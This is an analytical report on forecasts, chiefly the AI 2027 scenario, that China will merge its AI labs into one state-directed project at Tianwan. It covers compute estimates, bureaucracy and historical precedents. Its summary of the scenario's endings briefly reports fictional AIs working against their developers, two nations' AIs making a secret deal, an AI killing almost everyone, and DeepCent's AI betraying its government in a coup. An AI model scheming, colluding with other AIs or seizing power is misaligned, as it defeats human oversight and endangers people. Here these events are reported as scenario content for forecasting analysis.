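# Forecasts of a Centralized, State-Directed Chinese AGI Effort

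## Who builds and who steers advanced AI in China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some detailed scenarios of its arrival in the late 2020s assume that the Chinese government will merge the country's leading AI laboratories under one command, pool their staff and chips, and move the work to one secure place. This consolidation would go well beyond the subsidies and coordination that China already has. At the end of 2026, the leading companies are still rivals, and the officials who would have to merge them are spread across several bodies.

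### The companies and institutes

Private companies build most of China's frontier models, those at or near the best general capability available at the time. Four of these companies are large internet platforms whose older businesses help pay for the AI work. Alibaba, of Hangzhou, runs online marketplaces, rents out computing through a leading cloud service, and builds the Qwen models. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, has a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips*. Tencent, of Shenzhen, owns the messaging service WeChat and builds the Hunyuan models. Baidu, of Beijing, runs a search engine and a fleet of robotaxis and builds the ERNIE models. Kong and Li (2026), in the National University of Singapore briefing *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, count privileged access to commerce,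 finance, messaging and media among the strengths of Chinese model builders, and the platforms have most of that access.

The start-ups are younger, and models are their main business. DeepSeek, also of Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones and, by its own account, cost only $6 million to train. Z.ai, of Beijing, formerly Zhipu, builds the GLM models and runs pilot projects with government and business customers. *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the American research institute RAND, lists these two along with Moonshot AI and MiniMax as the country's model start-ups. Most of the leading companies, large and small, release their best models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify them. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American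 ones did six and a half months earlier.

Public institutes play a smaller role. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built the WuDao models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab do government-backed research. Some also test models and advise officials. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. A state project could draw on these institutes for staff. But RAND credited most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private firms, helped by state support, so a government that wanted the best model builders in one organization would have to take them from private owners.

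Huawei, a telecoms equipment maker based in Shenzhen, matters chiefly as a supplier. Its Ascend series is the main domestic alternative to the American company Nvidia's chips, and Huawei also writes the software that developers need to use Ascend chips. Other Chinese firms design AI chips too, including Cambricon, Hygon and subsidiaries of Alibaba and Baidu, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, attributes to Huawei more than three quarters of the processing capacity of all Chinese-made AI chips. Model builders have been slow to rely on Huawei's chips. In mid-2025 RAND found that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. In December 2026 The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* still cited experts who say that Nvidia's chips give faster results and that the Chinese alternatives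 need more power and cost more.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

A model acquires its abilities during training. For weeks or months, chips repeatedly run huge amounts of text and other data through the model, compare its output with a target, and adjust its billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce the error. In synchronous training, the usual method, all the chips exchange results at every step, so the slowest chip or connection limits the speed of each step. Developers therefore put the chips in one cluster, where a fast network lets them work on a single job.

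*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the trends in its data continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. This projection, made in April 2025, only extrapolates past growth, but it indicates how much money and electricity a country would need to stay at the front. As clusters have grown, the share held by governments and universities has fallen.

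Researchers and data are harder to count. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. Platform companies hold much of the most valuable data and have commercial reasons not to share it.

Running a finished model, or inference, makes different demands on chips than training does. A modest group of chips can answer a user's question alone, so a company can spread the work over many sites, and the speed at which a chip reads its memory often matters more than how fast it calculates. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200, which makes it a poor chip for training. Yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better at answering users than the older H100, which calculates far faster. *AI Chip Users*, a tracker by Epoch AI, a group that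 measures trends in AI, describes how developers split their chips among research experiments, training and running models for customers. A national total of chips is therefore much larger than the quantity available for any one training run.

### Counting and buying the chips

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (calculation with short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a little over three quarters of an H100's speed, so 650,000 of them come to about 499,000 H100e. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so two countries or companies with equal totals may differ greatly in what they can train.

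ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The largest part, roughly a million, was capacity that Chinese firms rented in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Chinese government could not gather those chips at a site in China, whatever it did with the companies. Another 900,000 or so came from Chinese manufacturers, some 460,000 from legal imports and about 450,000 from smuggling. The smuggling figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and puts the median at roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about two million, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure without the rented capacity.

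Comparisons with the United States vary more. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly sixteen to one. China's much smaller stock also has many owners. In Epoch AI's ownership data, "China" refers to chips that went to companies based there, and does not imply government ownership.

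American export controls account for much of the gap. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits. President Trump loosened the policy around the end of 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, a strong chip though no longer Nvidia's best. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips may not all have been delivered. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad by requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives them more than about 760 H100s' worth of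 capacity. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented machines then made up a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, and doubts whether the department will enforce the rule. RAND judges that separate controls on chip-making equipment have set back mass production of Chinese AI chips by years.

### The layers of the state

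China's government has a Party side and a state side, and the Party side is senior. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a mid-2026 guide to the bureaucracy, Sheehan places real political power with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines and through Party committees inside state bodies. The Politburo Standing Committee under Xi Jinping is at the top. Below it, Party commissions of senior leaders oversee broad fields, and some use a government body as their office, which gives them a staff to carry out their instructions. For example, the internet regulator is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi chairs. Since 2023 the science ministry has served as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang.

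The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans, and its ministries and commissions turn them into rules and projects. The national bodies' roles below come from Sheehan's account, and the description of local governments' tools comes from RAND.

| Body | Work on AI | Main hold over an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, the national computing network, coordination of AI policy across ministries | Funds and coordinates |
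| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulation of the internet, data and AI models | Licenses |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards, testing and certification | Sets standards and encourages |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy and major national science projects | Funds research |
| Provinces and cities | Laboratories, pilot zones, investment funds, vouchers for subsidised compute | Fund and encourage |

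The CAC's power is the easiest to see, because companies must register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this filing system as the main clearance mechanism for such services. For most of the past five years the tests have focused on politically unwelcome content, though the regulator and its standards bodies have begun to address cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The CAC can use this system to hold back a product, but not to pool two companies' chips.

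The NDRC has more to offer, since it influences large sums of public money and where data centres go. It became the coordinator of AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, when the leadership was alarmed by the gap with the United States. No official document has announced that role, and Sheehan, who warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, cannot say how the coordination works or how well. Public money is also modest compared with private money at the model layer. RAND mentions a state fund of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups, compared with tens of billions of dollars of investment by companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

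Much of the central government's steering is encouragement, which carries more weight in China than the word suggests. The leadership uses the 15th Five-Year Plan to show officials and companies which fields it favours. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments, describes the plan as a "central orienting document" for policy through 2030. The State Council's AI+ guideline of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, such as more than 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027. Local governments write their own action plans under the guideline, as Shanghai has for robots. Officials at each level have some freedom to choose which companies to back and how.

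An order to merge rival laboratories would cut across all of these mandates, so it would almost certainly have to come from the Party centre. Even there, Asia Society argues, Xi has balanced responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command. Cai Qi is involved in cyberspace and security, Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing has industry and state-owned assets, and the armed forces track commercial AI through a separate channel. The centre can impose its will on private technology companies, as it did in the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, but detailed compliance is harder to get. The National Data Administration, which the government created under the NDRC in 2023 to open up companies' data, reportedly met resistance when it tried just to inventory that data.

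Xi and the Standing Committee could probably force Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and the other AI companies to merge into one project if they judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Forecasters disagree about whether they will do this or whether the companies will keep building AI separately, with the state steering them from outside.

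## The single Chinese project in AGI scenarios

The best-known forecast of a merger is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In its month-by-month story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and by December is far better than the best people at every mental task. The story mostly follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. China responds to falling behind by putting its companies, researchers and chips into one project. The Chinese storyline is short, but the footnotes and a separate supplement on compute give enough dates and quantities to check that part of the forecast.

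### The decision and the merger

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, as a composite to avoid choosing among DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others they regard as serious contenders. By mid-2026 DeepCent gets impressive results from few chips but is about six months behind OpenBrain. The authors reason that release dates can understate the gap. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, but they think OpenAI probably had something as good as R1 a few months before it launched o1.

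The gap lasts because China is short of compute. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute, which it maintains by smuggling chips, buying older ones, and making its own, which are about three years behind the best chips Taiwan makes for American firms. This mix of chips is hard to work with, and supply is a constant worry. The companies also lack government support. China's General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software and distrusted software companies, although the Party has already been pushing hard on semiconductors.

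In mid-2026, hawks in the Chinese Communist Party convince the General Secretary that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he starts to centralize Chinese AI research. AI 2027 calls this nationalization, a word that usually means state ownership, but it doesn't describe any change in who owns the companies. They combine their work in stages. At first they share only ideas while they finish the work they have already started. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights (the trained parameters) and dividing tasks among their data centres. For example, one campus might do the first long stage of training a new model while another generates training data for it and a third runs experiments. About a year after the effort begins, all the best researchers belong to a collective under DeepCent that shares algorithms, datasets and chips.

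Outsiders would have trouble seeing the early stages, because companies could exchange ideas privately for months without visibly changing their products. Moving the best researchers from several rival firms into one organization would be much harder to hide, but in the story that move is not complete until about mid-2027.

### The zone at Tianwan

Also in mid-2026, the government creates a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at Tianwan, a real nuclear power plant on the coast of Jiangsu province. The zone will have a huge data centre for DeepCent, along with secure offices and housing to which the researchers will eventually move. In the story, the DeepCent collective now uses almost 50% of China's AI compute, including chips in the companies' existing data centres, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone. The zone has enough power for the largest single-site cluster in the world, but it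 starts out nearly empty and is at least a year away from having the chips to use that power.

The scenario explains why these shares are not higher. Much of the other half of China's compute runs services, especially the recommendation systems of social networks and other internet companies, and much of it sits in small clusters scattered around the country. Companies had also already secured many large orders of new chips for other purposes, and they do not want to give all their compute to the national project. They can therefore still resist the state a little, even after the supposed nationalization. Their resistance fades quickly, and by the end of 2026 more than 90% of new chips go to the zone, but the scenario does not explain what changes the companies' minds.

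It is also unclear why the project needs one site. In late 2025 OpenBrain's compute is spread over several campuses across the United States, with a total of 2.5 million H100e and a power draw of 2 gigawatts. Fibre cables let these campuses work almost as if they were next door, and DeepCent could in principle link data centres in different provinces the same way. The zone's clearest advantage in the story is security. The cyberattacks that the American president orders on DeepCent in February 2027 do little immediate damage because the zone has cut its outside connections and divided its staff and systems into compartments.

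### Checking the numbers

| Date in the story | China's AI compute | Compute in the zone | Zone's power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.5 million H100e | None | None |
| Mid-2026 | 3 million H100e | Not stated | Not stated |
| February 2027 | 5 million H100e (implied) | 2 million H100e (40%) | 2 GW |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million H100e (implied) | 5 million H100e (60%) | 4 GW |

Smuggling (450,000), Huawei's production (800,000) and legal imports (250,000) account for the growth from 1.5 to 3 million H100e. The 3 million total is also consistent with *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025), who co-wrote the scenario. *Compute Forecast* projects 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Steady growth between these would give about 27 million in mid-2026, and 12% of that is a little over 3 million.

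Some parts of the footnote's estimate are less convincing. It counts two million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips as 800,000 H100e, or 0.4 each, but at Epoch AI's rate of more than three quarters, they would be worth about 1.5 million H100e. The footnote's total of 3 million turned out close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for April 2026, but ChinaTalk's figure includes capacity rented abroad, while the footnote places all 3 million in China.

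Dean counts some foreign capacity as Chinese. For 2024, he starts with the 9% of world compute that belongs to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. He then adds about half of the compute held by owners outside the United States and China, which brings the Chinese share to 14%. He does this because much of that compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thinks Chinese firms probably use it or smuggle it home. Up to a third of the compute he counts as Chinese might therefore be in other countries, where a merger could not include it.

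The figures for February 2027 are almost consistent. If 2 million H100e are 40% of China's compute, the national total is 5 million, which is 2 million more than in mid-2026. But 80% to 90% of that increase would be 1.6 to 1.8 million. The zone could reach 2 million only if it got every new chip or if companies moved 200,000 to 400,000 H100e there from older sites. The difference is small enough that rounding may explain it. The power figure is also reasonable. It works out to 1 kilowatt per H100e, compared with the 700 watts that Dean assumes for the world in 2026, as one would expect if China's chips are less efficient.

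By August 2027 the zone has 5 million H100e, or 60% of China's total, which implies about 8.3 million nationwide. To reach that, China would have to add more than 5 million H100e in roughly fourteen months, after adding 1.5 million in the preceding year. Dean expects Chinese chip production to rise and American export controls to stay poorly enforced. If either expectation is wrong, the zone will be much smaller, however determined Beijing is to fill it.

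In the main text of AI 2027, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute by August 2027. A footnote gives the share as 75%, including 15% outside the zone. The project's short summary goes further, with all new chips going to the zone, which has 10% of the world's AI compute. In the full story, China as a whole has roughly 10% in August 2027, and the zone has little more than half of that.

### Mixed chips and a stolen model

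Even with all its chips in one place, DeepCent would be using chips that are weaker on average and come from different makers, a problem OpenBrain mostly avoids. It needs more chips for the same work, and both the larger number and the mix of makers strain the network that connects them. Chips from companies other than Nvidia cannot use CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers rely on, so the training code becomes more complicated, slower and more likely to fail, and more of the chips' capacity is wasted.

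In the story, China solves this problem after its spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is an OpenBrain model that is almost as good as top human experts at research engineering. Kokotajlo and colleagues think overcoming the trouble with mixed chips mostly takes effort and testing, and Agent-2 is good at this work. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

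Without the theft, China's engineers would have to solve the problem themselves or with weaker models. The theft also explains much of the progress that might seem to come from the merger. DeepCent narrows OpenBrain's lead from six months in mid-2026 to two months in August 2027, but by then it has stolen the weights of Agent-2 and learned about the design of OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3. AI 2027 calls centralization China's "only advantage" at that point, and DeepCent still does research at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

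### What becomes of the zone

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when OpenBrain has found signs that its newest model is working against it and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model. In the ending where the company keeps using it, DeepCent is three months behind by November. The General Secretary offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and the Americans refuse. The zone does not appear by name again. Both countries later build networks of special economic zones, but these are for robot factories. The American and Chinese AIs then make a secret deal, the two governments unwittingly replace them with a jointly designed successor, and this AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

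The zone has a larger role in the ending where OpenBrain slows down. By December 2027 DeepCent works entirely from Tianwan. The zone's defences are strong enough to produce a stalemate in cyberwarfare, but with everything in one place, a single failure could stop the whole project. DeepCent therefore works more cautiously and adds internal checks. Sabotage and precautions against it slow the company by about 25%, and by 40% in February 2028. American AIs plan their attacks around what the zone must bring in from outside, such as chips, electricity and the few people who still work there.

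China also loses its advantage in centralization, because the United States merges its companies too. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. As with the Chinese merger, the scenario assumes that some compute can't be combined. American companies have 70% of the world's compute, but 20 percentage points of it are too scattered, too important elsewhere or too hard to secure to include. DeepCent's AI eventually betrays the Chinese government and helps bring about a coup in 2030.

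### How firmly the authors predicted a merger

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mainly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The merger begins in this period, but it is a political decision that does not follow from these trends. The notes to that chapter cite sources on smuggling, Huawei's chips and the state's semiconductor fund, but nothing for the merger itself, such as an earlier case in which Beijing combined rival software companies. The forecast also gives no separate probability for the merger.

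They chose the story's events by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started over many times until the whole seemed plausible. At a workshop early in the project, participants had to write a scenario that seemed at least as likely as any similarly detailed alternative they could find. A story can pass this test and still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose a merger had a 30% chance and three looser arrangements had 25%, 25% and 20%. The merger would be the correct choice for a single story, even though it would have a 70% chance of not happening.

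Dean's supplement does not add much support. He gives reasons for expecting China's share of world compute to stay at about 13%, but none for expecting 90% of it to go to AGI development by the end of 2027. He also gives two starting points for that increase, 20% and 40%, and only the lower one agrees with his estimate that Chinese AGI projects used 2% or 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2024. An increase to 90% would not show that a merger had taken place, because Dean projects the same share for Google, which would make that choice for commercial reasons.

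### Scenarios without a merger

Seven months after the original scenario, Dean, who co-wrote it, published one of his own in which China does not merge its laboratories. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), posted under his first name, describes what he considered a very central story of the future of AI, which shows that he did not think such a story required a merger. He wrote it in three days and warned that it was not well researched.

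In this version too, Chinese leaders become alarmed in the second half of 2026. They have pushed their companies to use domestic chips, and after a year of software bugs they see how far behind those chips are. They raise subsidies for the chip industry from about $40 billion to $120 billion a year, or from 1% to 3% of the national budget. The money creates "national champions" in chip design, manufacturing, memory and chip-making equipment, including Huawei, Cambricon, SMIC and NAURA, but the list has no category for companies that build models. By 2029 most government capital goes to research on chip-making equipment, and in 2031 China begins mass production with its own version of the most advanced type of lithography machine. The author had come to think this schedule was too fast even before he published the story.

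He writes in his summary that China was "already centralized anyway" when the final race begins. But in the story itself, several Chinese companies independently develop a new way of training AI in 2033, and Chinese AI companies are still buying chips in 2034. He may have meant that the state could easily direct the companies when it needed to, which is much less centralized than a single laboratory with one pool of chips.

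The two stories probably differ because of their timetables. AI that can replace the best human programmers arrives in March 2027 in the original and in early 2033 in the later one. A government with a year before the decisive period can do little except pool the chips it has. With six years, it can build factories to make many more while companies keep competing.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios to help officials plan for several possibilities, without predicting any one of them. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. In "The Plateau", progress slows and smaller open models spread widely. Analysts conclude that AI will not give either country a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades.

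Development becomes highly concentrated, but in private American companies ("Big AI"). Three companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. Chinese companies remain separate and serve mainly their home market, and they need months for training runs that take weeks in the United States. Beijing invests heavily in AI and semiconductors but does not start an all-out arms race. Özcan and colleagues give two reasons for its restraint: AI agents are changing the economy but are not yet decisive in war, and both governments know how hard it is for large bureaucracies to adopt them.

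China is well behind and short of chips in all three scenarios, but these conditions do not necessarily lead it to merge its companies. The leader in the original forecast merges them because he comes to believe that the race for AGI is urgent. Anyone who expects a merger therefore needs to show that Xi is likely to reach the same conclusion and to see a merger as the right response.

### Claims that events can test

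The Chinese storyline makes these dated claims:

1. Mid-2026: China's leader commits to a national AGI effort, and the leading AI companies begin sharing research through an official channel.
2. Mid-2026: China has about 3 million H100e, or 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best models are about six months behind the best American ones.
3. Mid-2026: The government has created a secure zone at Tianwan, with enough power for the largest single-site cluster in the world.
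4. Mid-2026: Almost half of China's AI compute works for one project, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.
5. End of 2026: The companies share model weights and divide work among their data centres, and more than 90% of new chips go to the zone.
6. February 2027: The zone has 2 million H100e, 40% of the national total, and draws 2 GW.
7. February 2027: China steals the weights of the leading American model. Within about a month, it uses its mixed chips almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs.
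8. Mid-2027: The best researchers from all the leading companies work in one organization under a single company's leadership.
9. August 2027: The zone has 5 million H100e, 60% of the national total, and draws 4 GW. The project uses another 15% of China's compute elsewhere.
10. December 2027: About 90% of China's AI compute goes to AGI development. In the slowdown ending, the merged project works entirely from the zone.

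## The case that Beijing will merge its AI effort

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, explicitly forecasts that Beijing will merge its AI effort. Much of the other evidence for a merger comes from writers who don't forecast one, including a historian of China's nuclear programme and several analysts of its science policy. They describe a state that has put its scientists under one command before and still has the means to do so.

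### Too few chips to divide

*Why America Wins*, an AI Futures Project blog post about the scenario, gives the simplest version of the scarcity argument. The United States has about five times as much compute as China, but both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. On this view, the important quantity is how much compute a single project has. Google, which probably has the most chips of any American company, has about 15% of the world's advanced compute. OpenAI has 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If Beijing combined ten percentage points of China's 15% share in one project, that project would have about ten times DeepSeek's compute and would match the top of OpenAI's range. Few other measures could change China's position so quickly while American export controls last.

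The argument's weak point is its claim that China cannot compete while its AI effort is divided. DeepSeek rivalled the best American models with its 1% share of compute, and leading Chinese models have since stayed only months behind. A defender of the forecast can reply that training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so a company that can keep up now may not be able to in 2028. But at that rate, a tenfold increase in compute from a merger would cover only about twenty months of growth. After that, the merged project would be short of chips again unless China had made or bought many more.

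Chip scarcity also may not explain why China's AI chips are dispersed. In a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, a character called the Skeptic points out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000. Their owners spread them across small sites and left many underused. The Skeptic argues that this happened because no investor believed in AGI enough to gather them. Someone who expects a merger can accept all of this and conclude that only the state could gather the chips, but the state would then have to believe in AGI more than investors do.

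### The bomb programme

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" is the Chinese government's later name for the crash programme, begun in the mid-1950s, that built the country's first nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. By 1962 the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, the economy was in crisis, and senior officials disagreed about whether to continue. That November Mao Zedong approved a plan for a special committee, and in December the Party leadership created it with fifteen members, including Premier Zhou Enlai.

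Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, writes that the committee had executive authority, so it could settle problems that the nuclear weapons ministry could not. When the ministry reported obstacles to uranium mining in January 1963, the committee issued eight decisions by March to clear the urgent ones. The atomic bomb project involved 26 ministries and commissions, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities. The ministry scheduled the first test for 1964 and divided the work into tasks, each with assigned people, a deadline and a method.

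China staffed its bomb program by order, sometimes moving a whole unit at a time. In September 1963 more than a hundred cadets from a military engineering college left the army and reported to the nuclear ministry for work at the bomb base in Qinghai. The leadership also stopped projects that competed for resources. It shelved the nuclear submarine, keeping a small design staff, and halted construction of the plutonium plants to finish the uranium line first. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb two years and eight months later, a step that took the United States more than seven years.

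Jiang, a former Party official at a nuclear plant, writes as an admirer. China had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible, though France knew it too and took eight and a half years. Cheung (2025) gives a more measured account in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, attributing the success to leaders who chose very few projects, commanded them from the top and mobilised everyone they needed. An acute foreign threat made this easy to justify. Cheung adds that the originality was mostly in research and development, and that China produced few strategic weapons in those years.

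AI differs from the bomb in ways that weaken the precedent. The state was the bomb's only customer, whereas AI companies sell to the public. The bomb's designers had a clear goal that other countries had already reached, but researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. The government could stop work on the submarine and build it later, but if work on a company's models stopped, the company could lose users, income and staff to a rival.

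The best reply from people who expect a merger is that Beijing would have a clearer goal if an American company built a system that could do AI research by itself. Beijing would then know that such a system was possible and roughly how much compute it took, much as it knew in 1964 that a hydrogen bomb was possible. They can also point out that the merger in AI 2027 leaves the companies' internet businesses running. Even so, the bomb programme is better evidence that Beijing would put AI work under one command than that it would move the work into one laboratory. The programme's 900 participating organisations stayed in their own provinces and mostly kept their own staff. This is closer to the early stage of the merger in AI 2027, when work is divided between sites, than to the zone at Tianwan.

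### The new whole-nation system

In China's whole-nation system, or *juguo tizhi*, the state mobilises ministries, firms and scientists for one priority goal. Xi said in 2016 that the ability to concentrate effort on big things was China's greatest advantage. In 2019 the Party's Central Committee called for a "new" whole-nation system for core technologies, and in 2022 a commission chaired by Xi adopted a detailed resolution on it. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Xi instructed officials in April 2025 to apply the system to AI.

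Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Party wants both wide use of AI and frontier breakthroughs, whereas many foreign analysts think Beijing cares mainly about putting AI to use in industry. In his view, wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China control of general intelligence without depending on foreigners. He traces the ambition from a 2017 plan that made general AI theory a research goal, through Xi's Politburo sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025, to the AI+ guideline of August 2025, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He sees AGI as now a top-priority project in a planning system that the Party is centralising. Cheung sees the same centralisation in the Party's science commission, which he thinks has returned the leadership of science almost to its Cold War form.

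Johnson writes that a 2025 intellectual property plan requires firms in major state projects to contribute their own intellectual property to national pools and accept central arbitration. He expects the state to require companies like DeepSeek to share data and coordinate their research with its priorities. Of the measures he describes, this is the closest to the first stage of the fictional merger, the sharing of ideas.

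But in Johnson's account state institutions, laboratories and firms act "in concert", and he does not forecast a single laboratory. He says the government expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. The new system also differs from the old one, which relied on a planned economy and administrative control, according to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026). Cheung says the state used to give a project, usually, to one research organisation. Now it prefers to choose teams from many fields by competition and to use private money as well as its own. For the Chang'e 4 moon mission, for example, it accepted bids from institutions outside the aerospace industry. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes firms as co-creators of national strategy and lists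 the successes that Beijing claims for the system, including the moon missions, the Beidou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. State organisations led all of these, so none shows that the system can combine private rivals.

Two details in Cheung's study support the case for a merger. First, the state has set up about two dozen central innovation consortia, in which state firms, universities and private companies work on a shared problem. Central agencies form the most important ones and appoint a state-owned firm to lead each. Beijing could use the same procedure to put one AI company in charge of the others, although the fields Cheung lists, such as industrial software and carbon capture, do not include AI models. Second, the new science commission is secretive. By mid-2024 it had approved several major national projects but publicly announced only one, so the lack of an announced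 AGI project is weaker evidence against a merger than it would be in a more open country.

### The Believer

The other character in ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer, argues that China is racing to build AGI. That is a different claim from predicting a merger, but a government with no interest in AGI would have little reason to merge its AI effort.

The Believer first cites official statements. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The Believer thinks that so soon after ChatGPT's release, the leaders must have discussed human-level systems. The Skeptic replies that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, soon explained the phrase as AI that can do many kinds of tasks. The Believer then cites a February 2025 article in the same newspaper by Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed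 Xi on AI. Gao wrote that AI was moving from its weak to its strong form and was a commanding height in great-power competition. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has promised that China would avoid unrestrained international competition, but the Believer reads this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans.

The other half of the argument is about funding. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of AI finance over five years, and its chairman named computing centres as a priority. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI hardware, and its chief executive called AGI the company's ultimate goal. The Skeptic answers that the bank's money comes to $28 billion a year and must also cover robots, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. An earlier state "megaproject" in AI spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.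 The Believer replies that China lacks giant clusters because export controls have kept the chips out, and that companies would build the clusters if they could.

ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic because it found no AGI moonshot and no whole-nation effort to centralise resources. It warned that this was a snapshot, and that its view could change if the government or big investors began to centralise resources radically while saying something different in public. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a US House committee, likewise says that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for the whole economy and are not aiming at AGI. Some of the Believer's evidence does not support the case for a merger even if it is right about China's ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all say they are pursuing AGI. If so, China already has several AGI projects, and Beijing would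 need a reason to merge them.

### A shock that changes minds

A foreign shock might quickly change the leadership's mind. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Strategic weapons research had been short of money since Deng Xiaoping turned the country towards economic growth, but China's leaders decided that the attack revealed a grave danger. They started the 995 programme, which Cheung says the top leadership oversaw directly. The armed forces and state weapons makers began work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. This is good evidence that a foreign shock can make a neglected field urgent, but weaker evidence that it would lead to a merger, since the state gave more work to organisations it already controlled.

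*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing has shifted its AI policy between control and growth since 2017 as its view of China's technology and economy has changed. An American breakthrough could therefore change policy again, though neither control nor growth requires a merger.

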